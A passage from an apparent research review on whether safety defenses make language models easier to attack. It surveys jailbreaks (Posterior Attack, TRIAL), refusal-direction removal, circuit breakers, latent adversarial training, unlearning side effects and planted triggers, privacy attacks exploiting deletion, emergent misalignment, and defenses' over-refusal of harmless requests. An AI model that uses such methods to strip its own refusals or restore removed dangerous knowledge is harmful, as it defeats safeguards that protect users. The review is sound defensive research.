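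Falcon3 poses another problem for the formula. It gave no harmful replies to 520 direct requests, and if p is zero, B must be zero for any J. Yet the attack succeeded 19.6% of the time. The true value of p could be as high as about 0.6% and still produce no successes in 520 tries, but J would then have to be around 40. It is at least as plausible that the prompt gets the model to write things it would never write in answer to a direct request, which is how jailbreaks usually work.

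Part of the problem may be that accuracy is a poor stand-in for J. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, a judge with a TPR of 81% and an FPR of 1% has the same 90% accuracy as a judge with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 19%, but the first has a J of 81 and the second a J of about 5. J also concerns harmful and harmless replies to the same request, whereas Hoang and colleagues describe testing accuracy on a set of harmful and harmless queries.

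Llama's large fall also has more than one possible cause. Direct requests also succeeded less often after the degrading training, at 1.2% instead of 2.9%. In the formula, that would account for about a third of the fall in logit(B), though the estimate is based on only 15 successes before the training and about 6 after. The training task also resembled the attack, because both put the model in the role of an evaluator. Random rewards may have made Llama worse at playing that role, or less inclined to play it, without removing its knowledge of what is harmful.

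Hoang and colleagues describe degrading a model's judgment as a way to immunize it against their attack, but they tested the degraded models only with direct requests and with Posterior Attack. An eight-point drop in judgment might well make other jailbreaks easier, so a developer who adopted this defense would need to test it against them.

### Does safety training improve recognition?

The argument also assumes that safety training makes models better at recognizing harm. Studies of models' internal states suggest that much of this ability comes earlier, from pretraining on large amounts of text. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of models from five families. Using states from beyond the first few layers, the classifiers distinguished malicious requests from ordinary ones with more than 95% accuracy, and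 did about as well on models without safety training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pretrained models already distinguish moral categories, and that later training rearranges these distinctions rather than creating them.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a larger comparison, covering 18 pairs of models before and after post-training, the stage that includes safety training. It found no systematic improvement in how well a classifier could detect harmfulness from the models' internal computations. But in all 18 pairs, harmful prompts pushed the model more strongly toward refusal after post-training. In terms of the formula, post-training seems to lower p much more reliably than it raises J.

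These results don't settle the matter, because a researcher's classifier may extract information that the model can't use when asked to judge whether something is harmful. Post-training may improve those judgments, which are what Hoang and colleagues measured. A more direct test, which they don't report, would run Posterior Attack on two versions of a model that follow instructions equally well, only one of which has had refusal training. If the ability to recognize harm does come mostly from pretraining, the vulnerability would grow as models become more capable, and it would be wrong to blame the defense for it.

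Other recent work suggests that jailbreaks often succeed because the model recognizes harm but this doesn't trigger a refusal. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) studied prompts that surround a harmful request with a persona and a fictional scenario. When such a prompt worked, the model's internal activity still differed strongly between harmful and harmless requests where it read the request, but differed less where its answer began. Reversing some of the internal changes caused by the roleplay restored refusal.

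Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that models recognize harmful content while they are writing it, even when they failed to recognize the request as harmful. Their defense trains the internal signals for harm and refusal to become active together, both when the model reads a request and when it answers. Average jailbreak success fell to less than a quarter of its original level on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and over-refusal also fell. Recognition made these models safer because training tied it to refusal, whereas the judgment training in *Safety Paradox* rewarded only correct verdicts. The three attacks for which they examined the models' internal signals used personas, rewording and computer code, so it is not yet known whether the link between recognition and refusal would hold when an attacker asks the model to judge harm.

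### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice what a prompt is really asking for. Hoang and colleagues varied how much reasoning several models did before responding to Posterior Attack.

| Model | Attack success without reasoning | Attack success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.7% | 91.2% (low), 6.9% (medium), 0.2% (high) |
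| GPT-5 | 99.0% (GPT-5 Chat) | 33.7% (low), about 51.5% (medium and high) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 98.8% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94–96% | 94–96% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 43.5% | 95.2% |

Reasoning almost eliminated the attack on GPT-OSS-20B, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B resisted it completely at the highest setting. Hoang and colleagues credit deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall written safety rules and apply them in its reasoning. GPT-5 benefited less, and it was somewhat easier to attack with more reasoning than with a little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only about 120 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning at every setting, so the experiment hardly tested whether reasoning affects its vulnerability. Qwen 3.6 35B became much more vulnerable with reasoning. Its 43.5% without reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the comparison of 30 models, where Hoang and colleagues say the Qwen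 3.6 family exceeded 80%, also without reasoning.

The GPT-OSS results are hard to reconcile with the claim that better judgment always makes a model more vulnerable. A model that recalls the rules and works out that a reply would break them is using its judgment to refuse. Whether judgment helps the attacker or the defender appears to depend on how the model was trained to use it.

### Attacks through ethical reasoning

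*Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Chua, Thai and colleagues, 2025) makes a related claim about models that can reason through moral trade-offs. Its attack, TRIAL, uses a second language model to present a dilemma in which the harmful act looks like the lesser evil. If the target model's reply accepts that view, the attacking model builds on the reply for up to five more turns. On 100 harmful requests, TRIAL succeeded 87% of the time against GLM-4-Plus, 70% against Llama-3.1-8B and 46% against GPT-4o, but only 14% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Dilemmas based on four different ethical theories had similar success rates.

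These figures show that attackers can exploit ethical reasoning, but not that safety training made the models easier to exploit. Chua, Thai and colleagues didn't test less-aligned versions of the same models, and comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. TRIAL succeeded more often against GPT-4o (46%) than against GPT-3.5 (23%), but other jailbreaks that hardly worked on GPT-4o worked well on GPT-3.5, and the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

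In the tests that compared versions of one model, more safety training helped. On a different set of 100 requests, TRIAL succeeded 66% of the time against the standard Llama-3.1-8B. The rate was 13% with circuit breakers and 3% with training that has the model explain its safety reasoning before it answers, but both defenses also made the model refuse many harmless requests. Prompting the model to think step by step, without further training, changed the rate from 66% to 73% for Llama and from 44% to 36% for Mistral-7B, differences small enough to be chance.

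TRIAL also seems to work differently from Posterior Attack. Chua, Thai and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harm in the models' internal states. In Mistral, the classifiers detected the harmful dilemmas almost perfectly in the early layers but hardly at all by the fifteenth of 32, while detection of plainly worded harmful requests stayed at about 90%. The dilemma appears to suppress the model's recognition of harm, whereas Posterior Attack is supposed to succeed because that recognition is strong.

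They also propose a defense, Ethical Reasoning Robustness (ERR), that leaves the model able to discuss dilemmas. It trains the model to give practical help with harmless requests and, when following the request would cause harm, to explain the ethical issues without providing instructions. A small classifier reads the model's state at layer 12, before the signal fades, and outputs a number g between 0 and 1 for how likely the request is to be malicious. In the later layers, this number controls the strength of an added correction:

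output = W₀x + (g + ε) × A(x),

where x is the layer's input, W₀ the original weights, A the trained correction and ε a small constant that keeps the correction from switching off entirely. If g and ε were both zero, the model would behave exactly as before.

In the tests, TRIAL's success rate against Llama fell from 66% to 1%, and to zero when the training data included whole conversations. The version trained on whole conversations also refused 19% of harmless but alarming-looking requests, compared with 42% for the original model, but its score on a general-knowledge test dropped from 61% to 51%. Chua, Thai and colleagues generated the training data with TRIAL itself, so a near-zero success rate for TRIAL was to be expected. They also give two different lists of sources for their harmful training requests, and one list includes the benchmark they used for testing. Two older jailbreaks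 succeeded 1% of the time or less against Llama with ERR, but none of these attacks was designed to get past ERR's harm classifier.

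## Do adversarial training and circuit breakers make refusal easier to remove?

The jailbreaks in the previous section work through the prompt. Someone who has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can instead switch off refusal inside the model. Adversarial training and circuit breakers can both change how a model represents refusal, which partly determines how hard refusal is to remove. One study reports that a form of adversarial training made refusal easier to remove. Of all the tests of these two defenses, it comes closest to documenting an increase in vulnerability, but its evidence is weak.

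### Refusal as a direction

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, each list has 2,048 numbers, which mark a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. Moving the activations in one direction through that space can change one aspect of the model's behavior, such as the sentiment of its text.

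Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated

r = (mean activations on harmful requests) − (mean activations on harmless requests).

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with a mean of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r would be (4, 0), and the first number alone would separate the two kinds of request. Removing the direction would set that number to zero, moving a request at (5, 3) to (0, 3). Real directions mix all the numbers, but removing them works the same way.

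With the direction removed, the models answered many harmful requests that they had refused before. On a standard set of 159 requests, this attack succeeded 79.2% of the time against Qwen 7B, compared with 7.0% when the unmodified model was asked directly. Against Llama 2 7B, it succeeded 22.6% of the time with the model's usual system prompt and 79.9% without it. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and one refused to list the benefits of yoga. Removing the direction hardly changed scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the model remains useful to an attacker.

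The attack requires access to the model's weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it, but someone who can only send messages to a model cannot. Arditi and colleagues estimate that the computing costs less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters.

They don't know what the direction represents, and suggest it could be something like harm or danger instead of refusal itself. Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 sets of refusals, covering reasons such as safety policy and lack of ability. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The basic effect has held up in later tests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), removing each model's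 own direction doubled its vulnerability to plainly worded harmful requests in all twelve models tested.

### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training for image classifiers makes small changes to the input, but a word can't change by a small amount. For language models, researchers can instead disturb the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that stand for the words before the first layer. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, disturbs the activations further inside the model. Each round has three steps:

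1. The early layers, f, turn an input x into activations f(x).
2. A search looks for the disturbance δ, no larger than a fixed size ε, that most increases the error in the model's answer.
3. Training adjusts the model so that it gives the right answer y despite the disturbance.

If g stands for the remaining layers and ℓ for the error, training minimizes

Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ).

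Activations represent more abstract features than the input does, so disturbing them might imitate the effect of attacks that the developer hasn't thought of.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat: the standard model, one with adversarial training on embeddings, and one with latent adversarial training (LAT) at the fourth layer. They calculated a refusal direction for each version from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then removed that direction while the model responded to 520 harmful requests.

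LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although they expected it to spread refusal over more. They split the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts into components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much of the variation each explains. The first two components explained 74% of the variation in the LAT model, far more than in the other versions. The last three columns of the table show how often each version still refused after the attack, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

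| Version | Variation explained by first component | By first two | Refusals left, own vector | Refusals left, standard model's vector | Refusals left, LAT model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.4% | 54.2% | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding training | 43.8% | 48.6% | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 54% | 74% | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more resistant to vectors from other models but more vulnerable to its own. The first claim has some support, since the LAT model refused 25.8% of requests under the standard model's vector, while the standard model refused 20.4%. The second is based on the LAT model refusing 16.9% under its own vector. That is 18 fewer requests out of 520 than the standard model refused under its own vector, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

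When each version was attacked with its own vector, the embedding-trained version still refused 38.1% of requests and the LAT version 16.9%. This gap is weak evidence that LAT makes refusal easier to remove, because the embedding-trained version's own vector was a poor attack on it. The LAT model's vector cut that version's refusals to 13.7%. It was also the stronger attack on the standard model, cutting its refusals to 10.8%. Under the most successful attack tested against each version, the LAT version refused most often, and its lead over the standard model is about 2.9 standard errors.

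Which comparison is fairer depends on the attacker's resources. Using the LAT vector against the standard model requires someone to train a LAT version first, and an attacker with that much time might also find a better attack on the LAT model. With one vector per model and no further effort, the study shows a small increase that may not be real. It also tests only one base model and counts refusals rather than harmful answers.

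### How circuit breakers work

Refusal training and LAT both teach a model to give a safe answer, while circuit breakers disrupt the internal state that leads to a harmful one. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that trains the model on a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary conversations. The harmful texts often leave out the user's request and keep only the harmful answer, because a model that already refuses would otherwise never reach the state that the training needs to disrupt.

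Let h_old be the original model's activations on a text and h_new those of the model in training. On harmful texts, training minimizes

max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)),

where the cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. On ordinary texts, it minimizes the distance ‖h_new − h_old‖, so that normal behavior stays the same. The first goal dominates early in training, and the two have equal weight by the end. When a finished model starts on a harmful answer, its activations move somewhere unrelated to the original ones, and the text often turns into gibberish.

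Zou and colleagues tested the undefended models too. These are their attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Attack | Undefended | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Concept-vector attack | 91.2% | 8.7% |

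The embedding attack optimizes the numbers that represent the input words, and the concept-vector attack shifts the model's activations along a refusal direction. Attack success rates fell in all ten tests on the Llama model and all ten on a Mistral model. Llama also became somewhat less useful, refusing 6.2% of ordinary conversations, up from 2.2%.

### Reported failures of circuit breakers

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) later improved the embedding attack and reached a much higher success rate, 100% against both defended models. Part of the gain came from sampling more answers per request. Against the defended Llama, the improved attack succeeded 51.7% of the time with one answer and 100% with 20.

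They also reached 100% against three ordinary models, but none was the undefended version of a model they had tested with circuit breakers. The best available figures for those undefended versions are 80.4% and 92.1%, which Zou and colleagues measured with the weaker attack. A stronger attack would presumably succeed at least as often, which leaves little room for circuit breakers to have increased the success rate. The defense almost certainly just fails to cover this attack, rather than making the models more vulnerable to it.

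Multi-turn conversations are another weak point, and Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn ones. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced testers to attack defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct through a chat interface. Each tester had up to 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests, and a second or third tester sometimes tried again.

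| Defense | Success of human testers | Success of any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT (a variant aimed at particular harmful behaviors) | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| Cygnet (circuit breakers plus related methods) | 70.4% | 0% (Zou and colleagues' own tests) |

The testers didn't attack the undefended model, so these results don't show an increase in vulnerability or strictly establish a coverage gap. The only hint of a baseline comes from one tester, who had experience with the normal Llama 3 and found the LAT version "marginally more difficult to break."

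The figures for Cygnet are more suggestive. Cygnet, which adds further protection to circuit breakers, did better than the plain circuit-breaker model against automated attacks, but human testers succeeded against it more often, by about four standard errors. The testers varied in skill and experience, however, and the two models differ in other ways, including Cygnet's higher scores on ability tests. The comparison also left out the undefended model, so it provides little evidence about whether either defense did harm.

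Compared with a proper baseline, circuit breakers reduced the success rate of concept-vector attacks from 91.2% to 8.7% on Llama and from 73.7% to 6.2% on Mistral. Zou and colleagues also tested a Mistral model with adversarial training on attacked prompts, and the same attack succeeded 30.7% of the time. That model's other training differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that adversarial training made refusal easier to remove.

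By contrast, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on the refusal direction easily bypass existing defenses. A more persistent attacker may explain the disagreement. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a test on Llama-3.1-8B in which the attacker kept the best of 96 attempts to remove refusal. The attack succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against models with defenses against harmful fine-tuning, and 99% of the time without a defense. These defenses failed to cover this attack, or at best helped slightly. None of these tests shows that circuit breakers made a model more vulnerable.

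### Making refusal harder to remove

If refusal is fragile because it depends on one direction, a developer can train the model to refuse without it. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) does this by removing the direction during training while teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. According to Young, this cut the success of the removal attack on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. Xie and colleagues remove the direction at random layers and positions, and train the model to recover after it has begun a harmful answer. They report about 95% lower attack success across four model families and six attacks.

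Another approach changes the wording of refusals. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that refusal ends up in so few directions partly because training examples tend to open with the same words. The paper measures concentration by stable rank. For a matrix M whose rows show how each harmful request shifts the activations, this is

sr(M) = (sum of the squared singular values of M) / (largest squared singular value of M).

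A singular value measures how strongly the rows vary along one component. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows point the same way and rises as they spread out. For the opening words themselves, the formula reduces to 1 divided by the share of refusals that use the most common opening. The result is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word and 16 if the training data uses 16 different first words equally often.

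To test the idea, Labunets trained copies of OLMo-2-1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings, and compared the copies when each first refused about 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more varied openings had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals when a single direction was removed. The study covers one small model and didn't test attacks that remove several directions.

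If the shares of variation in the LAT results come from an equivalent calculation, stable rank is 1 divided by the first component's share. That gives about 1.9 for the LAT model, 2.0 for the standard model and 2.3 for the model with embedding training. When each model is attacked with its own vector, the refusal rates that remain follow the same order. But the order changes when all three are attacked with the LAT model's vector, so the concentration of variation alone doesn't determine how well a model resists.

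*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) also makes models refuse in longer responses, which spread the refusal signal over more tokens. Young reports that removing the refusal direction then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in models without the defense. Young warns that defenses built around this direction may stop being useful against methods that don't rely on finding it.

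Newer models aren't consistently harder to attack. Young compared an older and a newer release in five pairs of open models, using 972 harmful prompts. After attacks that remove directions, the newer release kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one. After an attack that doesn't rely on a direction, it kept between 26 points less and 34 points more. Only the OLMo pair's increase in resistance clearly exceeded the variation between runs. The releases differ in much more than their safety training, so these results can't isolate the effect of any one defense or serve as a replication of the LAT comparison.

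### Open weights and interfaces

For an open-weight model, the small increase that Abbas and colleagues report would make little practical difference even if it were real. Removing the standard model's own refusal direction already eliminated about four fifths of its refusals. An attacker with the weights can also try many vectors, use embedding attacks or fine-tune the model, so a developer can't rely on refusal once the weights are public.

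Users who reach the model only through an interface can't remove a direction, even if they have a vector from a similar open model that would work. An insider could still misuse the weights, or a thief could obtain them. Refusal directions may also matter for ordinary jailbreaks, since Yu and colleagues found that four kinds of jailbreak shift activations away from refusal, and that restoring the refusal signal made most of them fail. But the available figures suggest that LAT helps against such jailbreaks. In tests by Li and colleagues, optimized text added to the prompt succeeded 2.9% of the time against the LAT version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Zou and colleagues, who used a different judge, measured 44.5% against the undefended model. Long conversations are the more pressing problem for these models, because they need no access to the weights and succeeded on more than half of the requests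 against every defense in the human tests.

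## What can unlearning and corrective fine-tuning leave behind?

Circuit breakers leave dangerous knowledge in a model and are meant to stop the model from revealing it. Unlearning goes further and is meant to make the model behave as if it had never learned the material. Developers also use further training to correct bad behavior a model learned from earlier training data. Both methods repair an existing problem, so the undefended baseline is the model before the repair.

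### A forgotten word as an accidental trigger

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a common method for removing dangerous knowledge, works much like a circuit breaker. It uses a forget set of texts about the dangerous subject and a retain set of ordinary texts. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, describe it as minimizing the average of

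a × ‖z(forget) − c·u‖² + b × ‖z(retain) − z₀(retain)‖².

Here z stands for the activations at one chosen layer of the model in training, and z₀ for those of the original model. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push, and a and b are weights. The first term moves the activations on dangerous texts to an arbitrary point, where the later layers can't use them. The second keeps the activations on ordinary texts where they were.

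The formula treats the dangerous content of a text and its ordinary words alike. A model can reduce the first term by moving its activations toward c·u whenever a word that is frequent in the forget set appears, whatever the rest of the text is about. "SARS-CoV-2" is frequent in the biology texts that researchers use to test unlearning, but it also appears in many harmless questions. When it does, the unlearned model's activations shift, and the answer may be wrong or garbled. Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor with the forgotten term as its trigger, although nobody planted it and it gives the model no new harmful ability.

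They removed knowledge of biological and cyber weapons from Zephyr-7B, an open model, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, first as written and then with one wrong option in each question replaced by "SARS-CoV-2". They tried nine unlearning methods: RMU, two variants of it (Adaptive RMU and RSV), and six based on preference training, which teaches the model to disfavor the forgotten text or to prefer an answer such as "I don't know." The table gives accuracy for five of them. Guessing would score about 25%.

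| Unlearning method | Dangerous knowledge | General knowledge | General knowledge, term added | Term added, with noise remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% | not applicable |
| RMU | 28.2% | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| RSV | 28.4% | 56.6% | 48.8% | 56.4% |
| NPO+KL (preference training) | 27.2% | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
| DPO+MSE (preference training) | 25.9% | 53.5% | 24.9% | 56.0% |

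The original model did slightly better with the term added, presumably because an absurd option makes a question easier. All nine unlearned models did much worse, and one did no better than guessing. The ordinary test showed a loss of five points at most.

Anyone who can add the term to the model's input, for example in a shared document, could spoil its answers on purpose. Dang and colleagues assume that users include the term by accident, which would make the spoiled answers only a loss of usefulness. The original model doesn't have this weakness, so the modified model is more vulnerable to disruption, though the test covered only one word in one format.

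In the paper's analysis, the term adds random noise with variance η to the activations. The output then varies with covariance η JᵀJ, where J describes how sensitive the output is to the activations. A stronger push (a larger c) should mean more noise and more errors. In the experiments, accuracy with the term added did tend to fall as c rose. Developers usually choose c by looking at accuracy on ordinary questions, where this drop hardly shows.

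### Adding noise to the training targets

The proposed remedy, random noise augmentation, changes only the second half of the training. The model has to match z₀(retain) + δ instead of z₀(retain), where δ is a small random vector with variance ν. This makes the model less sensitive to small shifts in its activations, including those that a forgotten term causes. Accuracy on questions with a forgotten term added improved for all nine methods. RMU recovered 5.0 of the 12.5 points lost and Adaptive RMU recovered 13.3 of 16.5, with little change in accuracy on the ordinary questions.

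The theory behind the remedy promises less than the experiments deliver. Dang and colleagues estimate the probability that the term no longer increases the model's error as

1/2 − (1/π) × arctan( √(η/ν) / (1 + g′/g) ),

where g′ and g measure how sensitive the error is to the activations with and without the term. If the two noise levels are equal and so are the two sensitivities, this comes to about 35%. More training noise raises it, but never above one half, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the term does no harm "with high probability." In practice, too much noise also began to lower accuracy again.

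More common ways of making a model less sensitive were unreliable. One preference-trained model that used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, scored 58.7% with the term added. But it also scored 51.9% on dangerous knowledge, so it had hardly unlearned anything.

When Dang and colleagues retrained the models on 5 to 1,000 samples from the forget set, those with the remedy appeared to regain the forgotten knowledge faster than those without it. The researchers suggest that the smoother internal states also make relearning easier. A developer who releases weights with the remedy applied would protect users from accidental failures but make it somewhat easier to recover the knowledge deliberately.

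### What a deletion reveals

For personal data, developers can avoid these distortions by retraining the model from scratch without the deleted records. Researchers often treat this method, called exact unlearning, as the gold standard. But even exact unlearning creates a second version of the model, and the difference between the two versions depends on which records the developer removed.

In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a membership attack that uses this difference. The attacker submits a person's record to a classifier before and after the deletion and compares the two sets of confidence scores. To interpret them, the attacker first trains imitation models on similar data, deletes records from them, and trains a second classifier to recognize the resulting changes. If the scores for a record don't change, the attacker can conclude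 that nothing was deleted.

Chen and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a randomly chosen deleted record above one that the model never trained on. Against a decision tree that fitted its training data without memorizing it, the standard attack on the original model had an AUC close to 0.5, no better than guessing. The attack that used the models from both before and after the deletion reached 0.89. For 85% of the deleted records, the deletion made the attacker more confident that the record had been in the training data. The damage was greatest where the original model had leaked little, because there was more privacy left to lose.

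The second model exists only because of the deletion, so it is fair to compare an attacker who has both models with an attacker who has only one, even though the first attacker has more information. The attack requires the attacker to have saved the model's earlier outputs for the right record. Chen and colleagues found that the attack failed if the developer released only the model's chosen label, smoothed its confidence scores, or trained it with differential privacy. Publishing only the highest confidence score did not stop the attack.

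Language models raise the stakes, because an attacker may recover the deleted text itself. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, assume an attacker who knows the first half of a deleted passage and has access to both versions of the model. For each possible next token, the attacker computes

log q = log p_new + w × (log p_old − log p_new),

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities from the model before and after the deletion, and w is a number above 1. Suppose the old model gives one token a probability of 0.4 and another 0.3, while the new model gives them 0.4 and 0.1. The old model alone would choose the first token. With w = 2, the scores are 0.4 and 0.1 × (0.3 / 0.1)² = 0.9, so the attacker chooses the second, whose probability fell when the passage was removed. The attack also ignores tokens that the old model considered very unlikely, which keeps the text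 coherent.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on three benchmark datasets, then repeated the fine-tuning with a tenth of the data deleted. The table shows how often greedy generation from one version, or their attack on both versions, exactly reproduced the second half of a deleted passage.

| Dataset and model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
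| MUSE, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP, Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Deletion therefore works almost perfectly against an attacker who sees only the new version of the model, but it makes the attack more effective for someone who kept a copy of the old version, as many users of open-weight models do. The increase ranges from a seventh to almost threefold.

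The size of that increase is less certain than its direction. Wu and colleagues' baseline attacker takes the old model's most likely continuation, while their own attack uses a value of w that suits each model. The main comparison also leaves out an attacker who contrasts the old model with the public pretrained model it came from. This attack requires no deletion, and earlier researchers had used a similar contrast to extract training data from image generators. If it works as well here, the deletion would account for less of the increase than it appears to in the table.

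### The privacy onion effect

A deletion can also affect people who never asked for one. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) used LiRA, the strong membership attack described earlier, to rank all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 by how exposed they were. The ranking used 200,000 models, so chance had very little effect on it. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new models on the rest and attacked again. The figures below give the share of members the attack found while misidentifying 0.01% of non-members.

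| Images attacked | Images used for training | Members found |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 least exposed | All 50,000 | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000 | Those 45,000 | 0.6% |

The people whose records remained were about six times as exposed as before, even though average exposure fell from 1.5% to 0.6%. An auditor looking only at the average would call the removal a success. Carlini and colleagues compare the data to an onion because removing the outer layer of unusual records exposes the next one.

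Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the way unusual records can hide others that resemble them. If a hospital's data includes two patients with similar rare conditions and one withdraws, the other becomes an outlier, and the retrained model has to memorize that record to get it right. In one test, the attacker's advantage over guessing rose from 42% to 80% for the ten images that became most exposed, excluding those with duplicates in the data. Removing only the 25 most influential images for each target produced more than half of that rise. For ten images chosen at random, the same procedure raised the advantage only from 34% to 42%, so the effect is local and small for most records.

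They also ruled out simpler explanations. Measurement noise wasn't responsible, because two independent sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical rankings of the images. The smaller dataset didn't explain the result either, because removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before. Adding 5,000 unrelated images with random labels didn't protect the remaining ones, which counts against the idea that the model had a fixed amount of room for memorizing and filled it.

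The people most likely to request deletion may be those a privacy audit has just identified as exposed, and removing their records is what does this damage. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker might even choose which records to have deleted to expose a particular person. In their tests with ten images that were almost perfectly safe at first, removing 25 chosen neighbors raised the attacker's average advantage from 2% to 14%. A real attacker would need some way to get those neighbors deleted.

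Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, report a broader effect on retained records. After exact retraining, a standard attack correctly identified 90.9% of the retained CIFAR-10 images as members, up from 80.3%, and it improved by 7 to 11 points on three other datasets. These figures count only correct hits, so an attack that labeled every record a member would score 100%. The increase might therefore come partly from the attack labeling more records as members, which would also explain why the effect seems so much larger than what Carlini and colleagues saw after random removals.

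Fu and colleagues' own attack avoids this problem by sorting records into deleted, retained and never used, and by penalizing mistakes between any of these categories. Comparing the two versions of the model exposes deleted records, and it also helped this attack identify retained records up to 22.7% better than the best attack on either version alone.

### Knowledge that was never removed

Many reports of failed unlearning instead concern knowledge that the method suppressed but did not remove. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes an attack that repeatedly retrains an unlearned model on two examples of the material it was trained to forget. On average, 20 rounds or fewer closed 74.7% of the gap in dangerous knowledge between the unlearned model and the original. When the unlearning included latent adversarial training,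 the attack closed 59.9% of the gap. Dang and colleagues cite other studies in which forgotten knowledge returned after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, or after quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found that a simple linear classifier could still extract the forgotten information from a model's internal states.

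These are coverage gaps. An attacker who recovers three quarters of the lost knowledge still has less than the original model would have provided without an attack.

Forgotten knowledge can also return through deliberate sabotage rather than as a side effect of unlearning. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Forgetting to Forget* that someone who controls the unlearning process can plant a trigger that brings the knowledge back.

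### Corrective training that hides bad behavior

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user, for example, may go on to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they have proposed several ways to prevent or repair it. *Conditional misalignment*, by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), tests three:

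- mixing the bad training data with harmless data
- training on harmless data afterward
- inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that requests or excuses the bad behavior, so that the model doesn't learn it as its normal way of acting

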